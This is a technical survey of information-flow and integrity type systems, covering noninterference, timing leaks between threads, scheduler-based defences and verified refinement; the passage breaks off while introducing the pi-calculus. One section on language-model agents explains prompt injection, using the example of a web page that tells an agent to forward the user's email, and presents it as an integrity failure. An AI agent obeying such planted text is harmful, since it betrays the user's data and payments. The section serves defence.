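# Information-flow and integrity type systems for concurrent and multi-agent systems, and their limits

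## Security labels, type rules and what they guarantee

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program reads it. An information-flow system labels each piece of data with how secret it is, how trustworthy it is, or both, and its rules reject or stop programs in which data could reach a place its label forbids. When these rules are part of a programming language's type system, a compiler can apply them before the program runs, much as it rejects code that adds a number to a date. The approach began with military computers in the 1970s, became a branch of programming-language theory in the 1990s, and has recently come into use in software agents built on language models.

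Ordinary access control determines who may open a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* (Smith, 2007) gives the example of a tax program on a home computer. The program must read the user's finances to fill in the tax return and send billing data to its vendor, so the user cannot forbid either. The user would like to know whether the billing message contains anything about the finances.

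### The lattice of labels

Most later work builds on the model in Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The model has a finite set of labels, a relation ⊑ ("may flow to"), and a join operation ⊔, which gives the label of a result computed from two inputs. She argued that these must form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least label above both and a greatest label below both.

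Her argument is that a policy that allows each step in a series must also allow the resulting flow. The statement `a := a` is harmless, so every label may flow to itself. Running `b := a` and then `c := b` copies `a` into `c`, so a policy that allows both steps must also allow `c := a`, which makes the relation transitive. For the join, suppose `c1`, `c2` and `c` carry the same label, and the policy lets `a` flow into `c1` and `b` into `c2`. A program can then multiply `c1` by `c2` and store the product in `c`. The join of the labels of `a` and `b` must therefore be the *least* label that both may flow to, since anything higher would forbid a computation whose steps are all allowed.

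The smallest useful lattices for confidentiality and integrity have two labels each, with public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Pairing them gives four combined labels, and data may flow from one to another only if both orderings allow it.

| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| public, trusted | a company's own price list | all four labels |
| secret, trusted | the password of its bank account | secret and trusted; secret and untrusted |
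| public, untrusted | a web page that anyone can edit | public and untrusted; secret and untrusted |
| secret, untrusted | a note that mixes the password with text from the web page | itself only |

Neither the password nor the web page may flow into a place meant for the other, and a value computed from both is secret and untrusted. The integrity order confuses many newcomers because it puts untrusted data at the top, just as the confidentiality order puts secret data at the top. It helps to read a label as a restriction on where data may go, with higher labels allowing fewer places.

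The confidentiality rules go back to a model that Bell and LaPadula began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) at MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force. In the mature model, a process may not read data above its own level or write data below it, a policy summarized as "no read up, no write down". Kenneth Biba extended the idea to integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His strictest policy, now called the Biba model, reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules, so a trusted process may not read untrusted data and an untrusted process may not write to trusted data.

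*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes confidentiality and integrity as symmetric, since confidentiality keeps data from reaching the wrong destinations and integrity keeps out data from the wrong sources. The paper also notes a difference, which is that a program can ruin the integrity of its data without outside influence by computing the wrong answer. A trusted label therefore means that no untrusted source influenced the value, which may still be wrong.

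### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can move from one variable to another in two ways. An assignment such as `leak := secret` causes an *explicit* flow, and anyone who reads the program can spot it. An *implicit* flow passes through the control structure instead:

```
if secret mod 2 = 0 then leak := 0 else leak := 1
```

Both assignments store a constant, yet afterwards `leak` holds the last bit of `secret`. Integrity can fail in the same way. If a program sends money whenever an email contains the word "urgent", the writer of the email controls whether the payment is made, even though the payment contains no text from the email.

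Denning noticed that an implicit flow can happen because an assignment does not run. In `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where `b` starts out nonzero, anyone who later finds `b` unchanged learns that `a` was not zero. Such flows are a problem for every method that watches a program only as it executes.

### The typing rules

*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) recast Denning's checks as a type system and proved them sound. Its language has only integer variables, assignments, sequences, conditionals, `while` loops and local variables. Each variable has a fixed label. The label of an expression is the join of the labels of the variables in it, and a constant can take the lowest label.

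Implicit flows call for one more ingredient, the program-counter label or *pc*, which records what one has learned by reaching the current point of the program. At the start the pc is the lowest label. Inside a branch on a secret it is secret. With the pc written out, as Sabelfeld and Myers do in their equivalent version of the system, the main rules are these:

```
x := e                    passes under pc  if  label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x)
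c1 ; c2                   passes under pc  if  c1 and c2 pass under pc
if e then c1 else c2      passes under pc  if  c1 and c2 pass under pc ⊔ label(e)
while e do c              passes under pc  if  c passes under pc ⊔ label(e)
```

The assignment rule covers explicit flows through `label(e)` and implicit flows through `pc`. After a conditional or loop, `pc` returns to its earlier value because the program reaches the next statement whichever branch it took.

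Volpano and colleagues wrote the rules without a separate pc. They gave each command a type of the form τ *cmd*, meaning that every assignment inside the command goes to a variable at level τ or higher. Their rule for conditionals reads

```
e : τ      c : τ cmd      c′ : τ cmd
------------------------------------
   if e then c else c′ : τ cmd
```

where the judgements above the line are the conditions for the one below. A command of type *secret cmd* writes nothing public, so it may stand in a branch on a secret. It may also stand anywhere that asks only for a *public cmd*, which is a weaker promise, and so the order on command types runs opposite to the order on labels. To say that a command has type τ *cmd* is to say that it passes with the pc at τ.

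Here is a program that passes. The variables `salary` and `bonus` are secret; `year` and `count` are public.

```
1  count := 0
2  if year = 2026 then
3     count := 1
4  if salary > 50000 then
5     bonus := 0
   else
6     bonus := count
7  count := count + 1
```

| Line | pc | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | public ⊔ public ⊑ public | passes |
| 2 | public | the test reads only `year`, so the pc stays public | – |
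| 3 | public | public ⊔ public ⊑ public | passes |
| 4 | public | the test reads `salary`, so the pc rises to secret in both branches | – |
| 5 | secret | public ⊔ secret ⊑ secret | passes |
| 6 | secret | public ⊔ secret ⊑ secret | passes |
| 7 | public | public ⊔ public ⊑ public | passes |

Line 6 copies public data into a secret variable, which the lattice allows. By line 7 the pc is public again. Now a loop over the same variables:

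```
1  count := 0
2  while salary > 0 do
3     salary := salary - 1
4     count := count + 1
```

| Line | pc | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | public ⊔ public ⊑ public | passes |
| 2 | public | the test reads `salary`, so the pc rises to secret in the body | – |
| 3 | secret | secret ⊔ secret ⊑ secret | passes |
| 4 | secret | public ⊔ secret ⊑ public | **fails** |

The checker correctly rejects the whole program because of line 4. When the loop ends, `count` holds the entire salary, although no assignment contains both variables.

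The rules also reject some secure programs. If a program writes a secret-dependent value to a public variable and then overwrites it with a constant, an observer who sees only the final values learns nothing about the secret, but the first write still fails the check. Sabelfeld and Myers show that any checker that rejects all insecure programs must also reject some secure ones, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is secure.

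### Noninterference

The property that the rules establish is *noninterference*: changing inputs that an observer may not see, or may not be influenced by, leaves what the observer sees unchanged. The formal version compares two runs. Write μ and ν for two memories, each of which gives every variable a value, and let ℓ be the observer's label. Say that μ and ν *agree up to ℓ* if they give the same value to every variable whose label may flow to ℓ. The theorem of Volpano and colleagues is then:

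```
If    c passes the type check,
      μ and ν agree up to ℓ,
      running c from μ ends in μ′, and
      running c from ν ends in ν′,
then  μ′ and ν′ agree up to ℓ.
```

In the four-label lattice, setting ℓ to "public, untrusted" makes the theorem cover only confidentiality. Two runs that start with the same public values end with the same public values, whatever the secrets were. Setting ℓ to "secret, trusted" makes it cover only integrity, so an attacker can change any untrusted inputs without changing the trusted results.

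The proof depends on two lemmas. An expression of type τ reads only variables at τ or below, and a command of type τ *cmd* writes only to variables at τ or above. In the case of a loop, if the label of its test may flow to ℓ, the two runs agree on every variable in the test, so they enter or leave the loop together. If the label may not flow to ℓ, the runs can execute the loop body a different number of times, but nothing in the body writes to a variable that the observer can see. The remaining commands follow the same pattern.

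Volpano and colleagues deliberately stated the theorem without run-time labels on values. Some earlier proofs used a modified definition of execution in which every value carried a label, and showed that the checker's verdicts matched those labels. Volpano and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the labels are right. Proving the theorem against the ordinary meaning of programs also let them accept a case that looks like a leak. A branch on a secret may create a *public* local variable and set it to 1 or 0 depending on the secret. The variable disappears at the end of the branch, and nothing inside the branch may write to outside public variables, so its value cannot reach them.

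No single run can show a violation of noninterference. With a salary of 60,000, the programs `count := 1` and `if salary > 50000 then count := 1 else count := 0` both end with `count` equal to 1. The first program is secure, but the second leaks whether the salary is above 50,000, and detecting the leak requires comparing this run with one in which the salary is 50,000 or less. For the same reason, a log of what a system did cannot prove that it kept its secrets. Properties that relate several runs to each other in this way are called *hyperproperties*.

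The theorem covers only pairs of runs that both finish. The program `while secret ≠ 0 do skip`, where `skip` does nothing, passes the check because its body writes no variable. It halts if the secret is zero and hangs otherwise, so anyone who can tell the difference learns whether the secret is zero. A guarantee that does not cover leaks through stopping, hanging or being blocked is *termination-insensitive*. The *termination-sensitive* form requires that two runs starting from memories that agree up to ℓ either both finish in memories that agree up to ℓ or both run forever.

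Closing the gap places heavy restrictions on programs. Sabelfeld and Myers report that the type system Volpano and Smith later built for the stronger property bans loops whose test reads a secret and all loops inside branches on secrets. Many designers accept the weaker form instead because they consider the channel narrow. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010) puts the leak at one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output as it runs. That estimate concerns secrecy. For integrity, the weaker form still lets an attacker hang the program with a well-chosen input, which may be all the attacker wants.

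The theorem also does not cover running time, which matters far more once threads share memory. Volpano and colleagues point out that adding a random-number generator breaks the theorem as stated, because two runs from the *same* memory can then end differently.

### Checking before the run and tracking during it

Type checking happens before a program runs. The alternative is to carry labels with the data during execution and stop the program when a forbidden flow is about to happen. Systems of both kinds also vary in granularity. Chong's lecture slides on enforcement distinguish fine-grained mechanisms, which label individual values or variables, from coarse-grained ones, which give one label to a whole container of code and data, such as a process.

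The advantage of checking programs beforehand is that a rejected program never runs. This matters because, as Denning points out, a program with access to a secret number *x* could deliberately cause *x* security violations, and its owner could then read the number off the log of aborted operations. But checking beforehand requires someone to declare labels in advance, and the code must be open to analysis. Austin and Flanagan turned to run-time tracking because type-based analysis does not suit JavaScript, whose variables have no fixed types.

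Run-time tracking has a flaw that the computer scientist J. S. Fenton found in the early 1970s. His abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, kept a pc label on a stack, raising the pc when it entered a conditional and restoring the old value when it left. This design is sound if variables have fixed labels, but not if a variable's label changes to the join of the pc and the labels of whatever the program stores in it. In Fenton's counterexample, `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public.

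```
1  b := false ; c := false
2  if not a then c := true
3  if not c then b := true
```

| Line | Run with `a` = true | Run with `a` = false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `b` and `c` are false and public | `b` and `c` are false and public |
| 2 | no assignment runs; `c` stays false and public | under a secret pc, `c` becomes true and secret |
| 3 | under a public pc, `b` becomes true and public | no assignment runs; `b` stays false and public |
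| End | `b` is true, labelled public | `b` is false, labelled public |

In both runs, `b` ends up as a copy of `a` with a public label. The tracker changes labels only when an assignment runs. When `a` is true, the assignment that would have raised the label of `c` is in the branch not taken, so `c` keeps its public label even though its value depends on the secret. A type checker examines both branches. If `c` is public, line 2 fails the check. If `c` is secret, line 3 fails unless `b` is secret too.

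One could avoid lowering the pc again, so that a process that has touched a secret is treated as secret from then on. This catches the leak within one process but causes *label creep*, the tendency of labels to grow more restrictive until they block useful actions. The leak returns when the code is split between processes. Denning put line 2 in one process and line 3 in another that runs after it, with `c` shared between them. The second process starts with a fresh pc and `c` is labelled public, so the secret leaks as before. By her analysis, two systems of the time, ADEPT and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, had this weakness.

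Other repairs are sound, but each has a drawback. Denning proposed a hybrid in which the compiler works out which variables a skipped branch could have changed and inserts instructions that raise their labels anyway. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule works purely at run time and stops the program whenever it tries to write to a public variable under a secret pc. This also stops harmless programs, such as one that sets a public variable in a secret branch and never uses it. Austin and Flanagan relax the rule by marking such a variable as partially leaked and stopping the program only if it later branches on that variable.

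Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, Fenton's program halts at line 2 when `a` is false and runs to the end when `a` is true, so an observer who notices the halt knows that `a` is false. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak. *Block-safe Information Flow Control* (Kozyri, Desharnais and Tawbi, 2016) shows that the leak grows when a system has more than two labels, because the labels used to decide whether to block can themselves carry secret information.

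### Agents and an invoice system

In AI, an *agent* is a program that lets a language model choose actions and feeds the results back to it. Each action is a *tool call*: the model writes the name and arguments of a function, such as one that sends an email, and the surrounding program executes it. The user's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls reach the model together as text, and nothing forces the model to treat them differently. *Prompt injection*, which exploits this, is text in data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's email. Researchers often measure defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted prompt injections. Its two main scores are utility (the share of tasks the agent completes) and attack success rate. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every tool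 call has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

In terms of security labels, prompt injection is an integrity failure. It is often also an implicit flow, because the attacker's text can succeed by influencing which tool call the model makes, even if none of that text appears in the call.

For example, a company might handle supplier invoices with three processes. The *reader* receives invoices from outside and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The *planner* decides what to do with each invoice, and the *payer* holds the bank password and sends the money. Invoice text is public and untrusted, since a stranger may have written it. The password, the company's register of supplier accounts and all payment orders are secret and trusted. Anything the company sends to a supplier has to be public.

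Suppose the planner is an ordinary program that pays small invoices automatically, and takes the account number from the company's register as a precaution against forged bank details:

```
if invoice_amount < 500 then order := registered_account
```

The test reads untrusted data, so inside the branch the pc is public and untrusted. Joining the pc label with the label of `registered_account` gives "secret, untrusted", which may not flow into a trusted order, so the checker rejects the line. The risk is real, because anyone who sends an invoice for 499 can trigger a payment. But a company that pays invoices wants its payments to depend on them, and under strict integrity it could pay only standing orders. Practical systems therefore allow endorsement, which deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, its counterpart for secrets. The 1996 theorem does not cover either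 operation.

The three processes also run at the same time and exchange messages, but the theorem covers one deterministic program running alone. Volpano and colleagues listed concurrency as an open question, including how soundness should be defined for it.

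## Threads, schedulers and timing

After a branch on a secret, the 1996 type system lets the program-counter (pc) label return to public. When several threads share memory, the time at which a thread reaches the next statement can also reveal the secret, and the pc label does not track that time.

Let `h` be a secret bit, `l` a public variable, and `idle n` a stretch of n steps that do nothing:

```
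Thread A:   (if h = 1 then idle 100) ; l := 1
Thread B:   idle 50 ; l := 0
```

Each thread passes the check on its own because the branch on `h` writes nothing and both writes to `l` store a constant under a public pc. Suppose a *scheduler*, the part of the system that decides which thread runs next, runs the two threads round-robin, one step each in turn, starting with A.

| | A writes 1 at | B writes 0 at | Final `l` |
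|---|---|---|---|
| `h` = 0 | its 2nd step | its 51st step | 0 |
| `h` = 1 | its 102nd step | its 51st step | 1 |

The final value of `l` is the secret. The leak survives turns of up to 101 steps, and the programmer can lengthen the idling to make it survive longer ones. Repeating the process for each bit copies a whole secret number. If `h` is untrusted and `l` trusted, the same code lets an outsider choose which of two trusted values takes effect.

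The example follows Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), *Securing Interaction between Threads and the Scheduler*. It is an *internal* timing leak, meaning that other code in the same system observes the timing, whereas an *external* leak needs an observer outside the system who measures time. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, draw this distinction and argue for focusing on internal leaks, which typically carry more data and are easier to control because one can check the other programs before running them. An internal leak also turns timing into an ordinary value, so an attacker who reads `l` a week later still learns the secret.

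### Guarantees about possible outcomes

The following two threads, adapted from Smith and Volpano's *Confinement Properties for Multi-Threaded Programs* (1999), leak under any scheduler that keeps giving both of them turns, not only round-robin. The public variable `t` starts at 0.

```
Thread 1:   (if h = 1 then while t = 0 do skip) ; l := 1 ; t := 1
Thread 2:   (if h = 0 then while t = 0 do skip) ; l := 0 ; t := 1
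```

If `h` is 1, the first thread waits until the second has written `l` and set `t`, so it writes last. If `h` is 0, the second thread waits instead. Either way, `l` ends up equal to `h`, and the 1996 rules accept both threads.

*Secure information flow in a multi-threaded imperative language* (Smith and Volpano, 1998) presented the first type system for such programs. Like the termination-sensitive system for a single thread, it bans loops whose test reads a secret and loops inside branches on secrets. The second ban rules out both threads above.

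A loop that depends on a secret can also leak information through whether it ends, and with several threads the leak can be far more than one bit. Volpano and Smith's *Eliminating Covert Flows with Minimum Typings* describes a Java applet that asks for a password and starts one thread for each character. Each thread loops forever if its character is "a" and otherwise reports "not a" to the attacker's server, then does the same for "b", and so on. The last report from each thread reveals its character, so together the threads reveal the whole password, even though each one passes the 1996 check.

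With the loop restrictions in place, Smith and Volpano proved *possibilistic noninterference*, which means that changing the secret inputs does not change the set of possible final public values. The theorem requires a purely nondeterministic scheduler, which may pick any thread at any step. A branch on a secret now always finishes, but it may take more steps for one secret than for another. To show that an outcome remains possible when the secret changes, the proof uses a second run in which the scheduler compensates for this difference by running the other threads for more or fewer steps. A purely nondeterministic scheduler always allows this second run, but a round-robin scheduler usually does not.

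Threads A and B show the gap. Under purely nondeterministic scheduling, `l` can end as 0 or 1 whatever `h` is, since either thread may run to completion before the other starts. The program therefore satisfies the 1998 theorem, but it leaks `h` every time on a round-robin machine. Smith and Volpano knew this and gave a more restrictive type system for round-robin scheduling in the same paper. They later wrote that a purely nondeterministic scheduler seems to need what Edsger Dijkstra called an "erratic daemon" to run it.

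Even a scheduler that really can produce every outcome may give the secret away through the odds. Zdancewic and Myers use a program with three threads that each make one assignment:

```
l := h   ‖   l := 0   ‖   l := 1
```

Both final values are always possible, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference. But if each thread is equally likely to write last, `l` ends up equal to `h` with probability 2/3, because the last writer can be either the thread that runs `l := h` or the thread whose constant equals `h`. An observer can therefore infer `h` from a few repeated runs. No type system discussed here would accept this program, because `l := h` is an explicit flow. The fault is in the definition of security, which a program can satisfy even though it copies a secret into a public variable.

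### Why refinement can destroy security

Replacing a nondeterministic scheduler with a round-robin one is an example of *refinement*. Engineers first describe a system with some choices left open, then build an implementation that settles them. Every behaviour of the implementation is one the description allows, but some allowed behaviours may be missing.

Most correctness properties survive refinement. If a queue never overflows in any run of the description, it never overflows in a subset of those runs. Noninterference, however, relates runs to each other, requiring that for each run with one secret there is a run with every other secret that looks the same to the observer. Refinement can remove the second run and keep the first. In the example, round-robin keeps the run in which `h` is 1 and `l` ends as 1, and removes the run in which `h` is 0 and `l` ends as 1. An observer who sees `l`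 end as 1 can then rule out `h` = 0.

A proof about an abstract model of a concurrent system may not apply to the machine that runs it. The repairs are to fix the scheduler in advance, quantify over all schedulers, remove the scheduling choices that affect whether the proof applies, or change the scheduler itself.

### Counting probabilities

Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, assume a scheduler that picks each live thread with equal probability at every step. *Probabilistic noninterference* then requires that the secret inputs leave the probability of each public result unchanged, and not just its possibility. They illustrate the difference with two short threads:

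```
Thread 1:   (if h = 1 then (skip ; skip)) ; l := 1
Thread 2:   skip ; l := 0
```

If `h` is 0, each thread needs two steps, so each is equally likely to write last and `l` ends as 1 with probability 1/2. If `h` is 1, the first thread needs four steps: the test, two skips and the write. It finishes first only if the scheduler picks it four times before picking the other thread twice, which has probability 3/16. Otherwise it writes last, so `l` ends as 1 with probability 13/16.

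The formal definition treats the program as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. A state consists of the remaining code of every thread and the contents of memory. Let *T* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and let *u* and *u′* be probability distributions over states. Write *u* ∼ *u′* if the two are equal once one ignores the values of secret variables. The program is secure if

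```
u ∼ u′   implies   uT ∼ u′T     for all u and u′.
```

If two distributions look alike, they still look alike after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Runs with different secrets proceed in lockstep.

To enforce the condition, Volpano and Smith keep the 1998 loop restrictions and add a command, `protect c`, which runs `c` as one indivisible step. Every conditional on a secret must be inside a `protect`. In the example, the conditional then takes one step whatever the value of `h`, and both probabilities become 1/2. The same style of definition suits programs that call a language model, because the model's output is a random sample.

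Nobody had shown how to build `protect`, and Russo and Sabelfeld show that a lock, which one thread holds while the others wait, is not always enough. Locks do prevent some leaks between threads. If one thread runs `h := 0 ; l := h` while another stores a secret in `h`, the secret can arrive between the two assignments, and putting a lock around each thread's code prevents this. But locks fail for threads A and B, because B can still run far enough to join the queue for a lock that A holds. Suppose A holds a lock throughout its conditional, every other command in either thread takes the same lock, and turns last 70 steps. If `h` is 1, A's turn ends in the middle of its idling. B then runs, finds the lock taken and joins the queue. When A releases the lock and asks for it again to write `l`, B is ahead of it, so A writes last. If `h` is 0, A writes before its first turn ends, and B writes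 last.

*Security for Multithreaded Programs under Cooperative Scheduling*, a second paper by Russo and Sabelfeld (2006), replaces `protect` with a mechanism that can be implemented. Under cooperative scheduling, a thread keeps the processor until it executes a `yield` command. Their compiler inserts `yield` after ordinary commands but never inside a branch or loop that depends on a secret, so no other thread can run until that branch or loop finishes. As a result, a long secret-dependent computation delays the whole program, and a secret-dependent loop that never ends hangs it. Secret-dependent branches also may not start new threads.

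Thread creation is a separate problem for every guarantee tied to one scheduler. Suppose a program runs the threads `l := 0` and `l := 1` alongside a third that creates two more threads if `h` is 1. A uniform scheduler still gives the first two threads equal chances of running first. But a scheduler that runs `l := 0` first when many threads are live and `l := 1` first when few are live reveals `h`. Russo and Sabelfeld note that even a small deviation from uniform choice can break the guarantee.

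### Security under every scheduler

In 2000 Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands proposed a condition that does not depend on the scheduler, usually known as *strong security*. Given two copies of a program, whenever a thread in one takes a step, its counterpart in the other must take a step with the same public effect. This must hold from any two memories with equal public parts, and again from any two such memories after each step, because another thread may have changed the secrets in between. The copies are then publicly indistinguishable under any scheduler.

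*A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs* (Mantel and Sabelfeld, 2002) extends the language to processes with separate memories that exchange messages. It derives the security of the whole system from the security of each thread, so one can check threads separately. This matters when a system's parts come from different suppliers.

Strong security also rejects thread A when it runs alone. Its result is always 1, but the number of steps it takes depends on `h`. Programmers can pad the shorter branch with idle steps, but Russo and Sabelfeld warn that padding can slow a program arbitrarily or even stop it from terminating. If one branch loops forever for some secrets, the padded branch must also loop forever for those secrets.

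### Removing the races

A milder condition follows from the observation that A and B leak only because they race to write the same variable. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs whose inputs agree on public data produce indistinguishable public behaviour, whatever the scheduler did in either run. In the notation of Zdancewic and Myers, with *m* and *m′* for starting states, *T* and *T′* for the traces (sequences of memories) they may produce, and ≈ for "the observer cannot tell apart":

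```
if m ≈ m′, and m can produce T, and m′ can produce T′, then T ≈ T′.
```

The possibilistic version requires only that *some* run from *m′* match *T*. Here *every* run must match, so refinement, which only removes runs, cannot violate the condition.

Zdancewic and Myers enforce the condition with a type system for explicit and implicit flows and a separate analysis that rules out races. The analysis requires a fixed order for any two accesses to the same memory location if at least one is a write. They compare traces one location at a time and ignore how long each value stays in place, since race-free code cannot detect the order of writes to different locations. Thread A alone is secure under this definition. The condition also allows one trace to be a prefix of the other, so an external observer can learn one bit from a program that hangs.

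The analysis therefore rejects even harmless races. The program `l := 0 ‖ l := 1` contains no secret, but it is rejected because its outcome depends on the scheduler. Zdancewic and Myers defend this by arguing that the code for one assignment may share a processor cache line with data that another program accesses only for some values of a secret, so the secret may influence which write comes last. They also argue that races are usually bugs. Their threads communicate by messages, because a ban on races rules out asynchronous communication through shared memory.

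Observational determinism can't be established by checking threads separately, because two threads that are each deterministic can race when run together. It also has no single agreed definition. Huisman and Ngo found that the published versions either accept some insecure programs or reject too many secure ones, and that a program that is secure by these definitions under one scheduler may be insecure under another.

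### Schedulers and libraries that know about labels

Russo and Sabelfeld's other proposal leaves harmless races alone and changes the scheduler. Their language has a command `hide`, which moves the current thread into a secret group, and `unhide`, which moves it back. Between the two, the scheduler runs no public thread. Thread A becomes:

```
hide ; (if h = 1 then idle 100) ; unhide ; l := 1
```

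B is now paused while A idles, so the order of the two writes no longer depends on `h`. Unlike a lock, `hide` takes effect immediately, and B cannot even join a queue. The type system tracks whether a thread is hidden, allows tests on secrets only in hidden threads, and forbids hidden threads from writing to public variables. Another command, `hfork`, creates threads that stay in the secret group permanently. For example, an airline's program can use `hfork` to upgrade a passenger whose secret mileage exceeds 50,000, while the main thread prints the ticket.

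The theorem holds for every scheduler that meets some basic assumptions and is noninterfering, which means that activity in the secret group never changes the order in which the scheduler picks public threads. An ordinary round-robin scheduler with one list per label qualifies. The guarantee is termination-insensitive, so it does not cover a hidden loop that never ends and freezes every public thread. It also requires replacing the scheduler, as Russo and Sabelfeld did in GNU Pth, a thread library that runs outside the operating system's kernel.

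The definitions disagree even on tiny programs:

| Condition | A ‖ B | `l := 0 ‖ l := 1` | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| possibilistic noninterference | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| probabilistic noninterference, in lockstep | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| strong security | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| observational determinism | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| noninterference under every noninterfering scheduler | rejects | accepts | accepts |

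The last row is correct for an attacker who cannot measure time. If the attacker can, thread A leaks even on its own, and only the two lockstep conditions catch it. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf point out in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* that attacks through timing and termination work in practice, so the choice of attacker matters.

Another approach forbids public writes after secret computation. Smith's *A New Type System for Secure Information Flow* (2001) lets a thread loop on a secret as long as it writes no public variable afterwards. Gérard Boudol and Ilaria Castellani independently designed a similar system. Barthe and Prensa Nieto later machine-checked the soundness of their system in *Formally Verifying Information Flow Type Systems for Concurrent and Thread Systems*. Neither system accepts thread A, which writes `l` after testing `h`.

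*Addressing covert termination and timing channels in concurrent information flow systems* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) turned this restriction into a way of structuring programs. Its library extends LIO, which tracks labels at run time in Haskell, and gives each thread its own label. A thread that needs a secret-dependent computation starts a new thread for it and carries on. Waiting for the new thread reveals whether or when it finished, so the library first raises the waiting thread's label to match the new thread's. In the example, A would hand its conditional to a new thread and write `l := 1` immediately. If A first waited for the idling to end, its label would rise to secret and the library would block the write.

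Stefan and colleagues' library handles leaks through termination as well as timing. They consider termination leaks much more dangerous in concurrent programs than in sequential ones. They used the library to build a web server that runs untrusted applications on users' private data. The drawback is that a thread can never resume public work after waiting for a secret result.

*Securing Concurrent Lazy Programs Against Information Leakage* (Vassena, Breitner and Russo, 2017) showed that Haskell's lazy evaluation undermines such libraries by reopening the internal timing leak. A lazy language computes a value only when a program first needs it, then stores the result. If a secret thread has already evaluated a shared value, a public thread that uses the value later finishes sooner and can win a race.

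### Proofs where types are too coarse

All these type systems give a variable one label for the whole program. *Compositional Non-Interference for Fine-Grained Concurrent Programs* (Frumin, Krebbers and Birkedal, 2019) discusses a program where one label is not enough. A record holds `data`, which is initially secret, and a flag `classified`, which is initially true.

```
Thread 1:   repeat forever:  if not classified then out := data
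Thread 2:   data := 0 ; classified := false
```

The variable `out` is public. A type checker that labels `data` secret rejects the first thread, even though the program is safe: the second thread erases the secret before it clears the flag. If those two assignments were swapped, the program would leak. Its security depends on what the code does and in what order, so proving it secure requires reasoning about the program's behaviour.

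Their system, SeLoC, does this in a *separation logic*, a logic for reasoning about which thread may use which part of memory and under what rules. The proof for the record sets up a protocol in which the flag changes from true to false at most once, and `data` never holds a secret after that. SeLoC also includes a type system built on the logic, so programmers can type-check ordinary code, prove the difficult modules by hand and combine the results. The proof assistant Coq has checked the soundness proof and all the examples.

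SeLoC establishes strong security, so the programs it verifies must take the same number of steps whatever the secrets are. One example stores a set of secret numbers in a sorted array. An ordinary binary search stops when it finds the number it is looking for, so its timing reveals whether that number is in the set. The verified version always runs for the full number of rounds and pads the array to a size that splits evenly.

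Equal step counts do not guarantee equal running times on a real processor. In *CommCSL*, Eilers, Dardinier and Müller (2022) attribute this partly to caches and to instructions whose duration depends on their operands, and add that manufacturers often do not disclose the relevant details. Assuming that equal steps take equal time is even less accurate for agents working in parallel, because a call to a language model takes longer the more text the model writes, and the amount it writes depends on what it has read.

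CommCSL therefore makes no assumption about timing. It lets secrets affect the order of operations and requires a proof that the order makes no difference. If A and B added 3 and 4 to `l` instead of overwriting it, `l` would rise by 7 in any order. For data that several threads modify, the basic method has four conditions:

1. The initial contents are public.
2. Secrets do not affect how many modifications each thread makes.
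3. The arguments of the modifications are public.
4. Modifications by different threads commute, so that swapping two of them leaves the result unchanged.

Any two runs with the same public inputs then apply the same modifications to the same starting value, perhaps in a different order, and reach the same result. A program has to treat the contents as secret until all the threads have finished, because the intermediate value depends on the order.

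Few operations commute completely, so Eilers and colleagues require commutativity only for the part of the data that will become public. In one example, threads fill a table with the addresses of households to contact and the secret reason for choosing each. If two threads store different reasons for the same address, the later one overwrites the earlier. The set of addresses is the same whatever order the threads run in, and the program publishes only a sorted list of them. The programmer has to specify this public view, and an automated verifier, HyperViper, checks the conditions. The original threads A and B correctly fail them because overwriting does not commute.

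Program proofs can also ensure that refinement preserves security. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires each step of the implementation to correspond to something the description allows. In addition, a step that changes what some thread can observe must have a counterpart in the description that does the same, and the security policy must treat both steps alike. If the description is secure, the implementation is then secure too. The model assumes purely nondeterministic scheduling, so it excludes internal timing leaks and covers only what threads can read from the state.

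Sun and colleagues applied the method to message queues in ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs apart on shared hardware. They found that two leaks known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore version. In a simplified version of the code, the function that sends a message adds one to the receiver's counter before it checks whether the sender has permission, and subtracts one again if it refuses. In a sequential analysis, the counter is unchanged, but a thread on another processor can read it before the subtraction. The other leak goes from receiver to sender. The function returns an error when the receiver's queue is full, so a receiver that may not send to the sender can still signal to it by emptying the queue or leaving it full. The secure version discards the message without returning an error, so the sender cannot tell whether it arrived.

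## Typing communication channels

In the second ARINC 653 leak, the sender learned something from whether its message had arrived, whatever the message contained. Programs that communicate by messages produce many such signals. Researchers usually study these signals in the *pi-calculus*, a very small programming language from around 1990 in which processes compute only by sending and receiving.

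### The pi-calculus

With conditionals added, the language has seven constructs:

```
x!v ; P               send v on channel x, then continue as P
x?y ; P               wait for a message on x, name it y, then continue as P
P ‖ Q                 run P and Q at the same time
new x ; P             create a channel x that only P knows, then continue as P
repeat P              run as many copies of P as needed
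if v then P else Q    continue as P or Q depending on v
stop                  do nothing
```

An empty message is written `x!` on the sending side and `x?` on the receiving side. A program takes a step when a sender and a receiver meet on the same channel:

```
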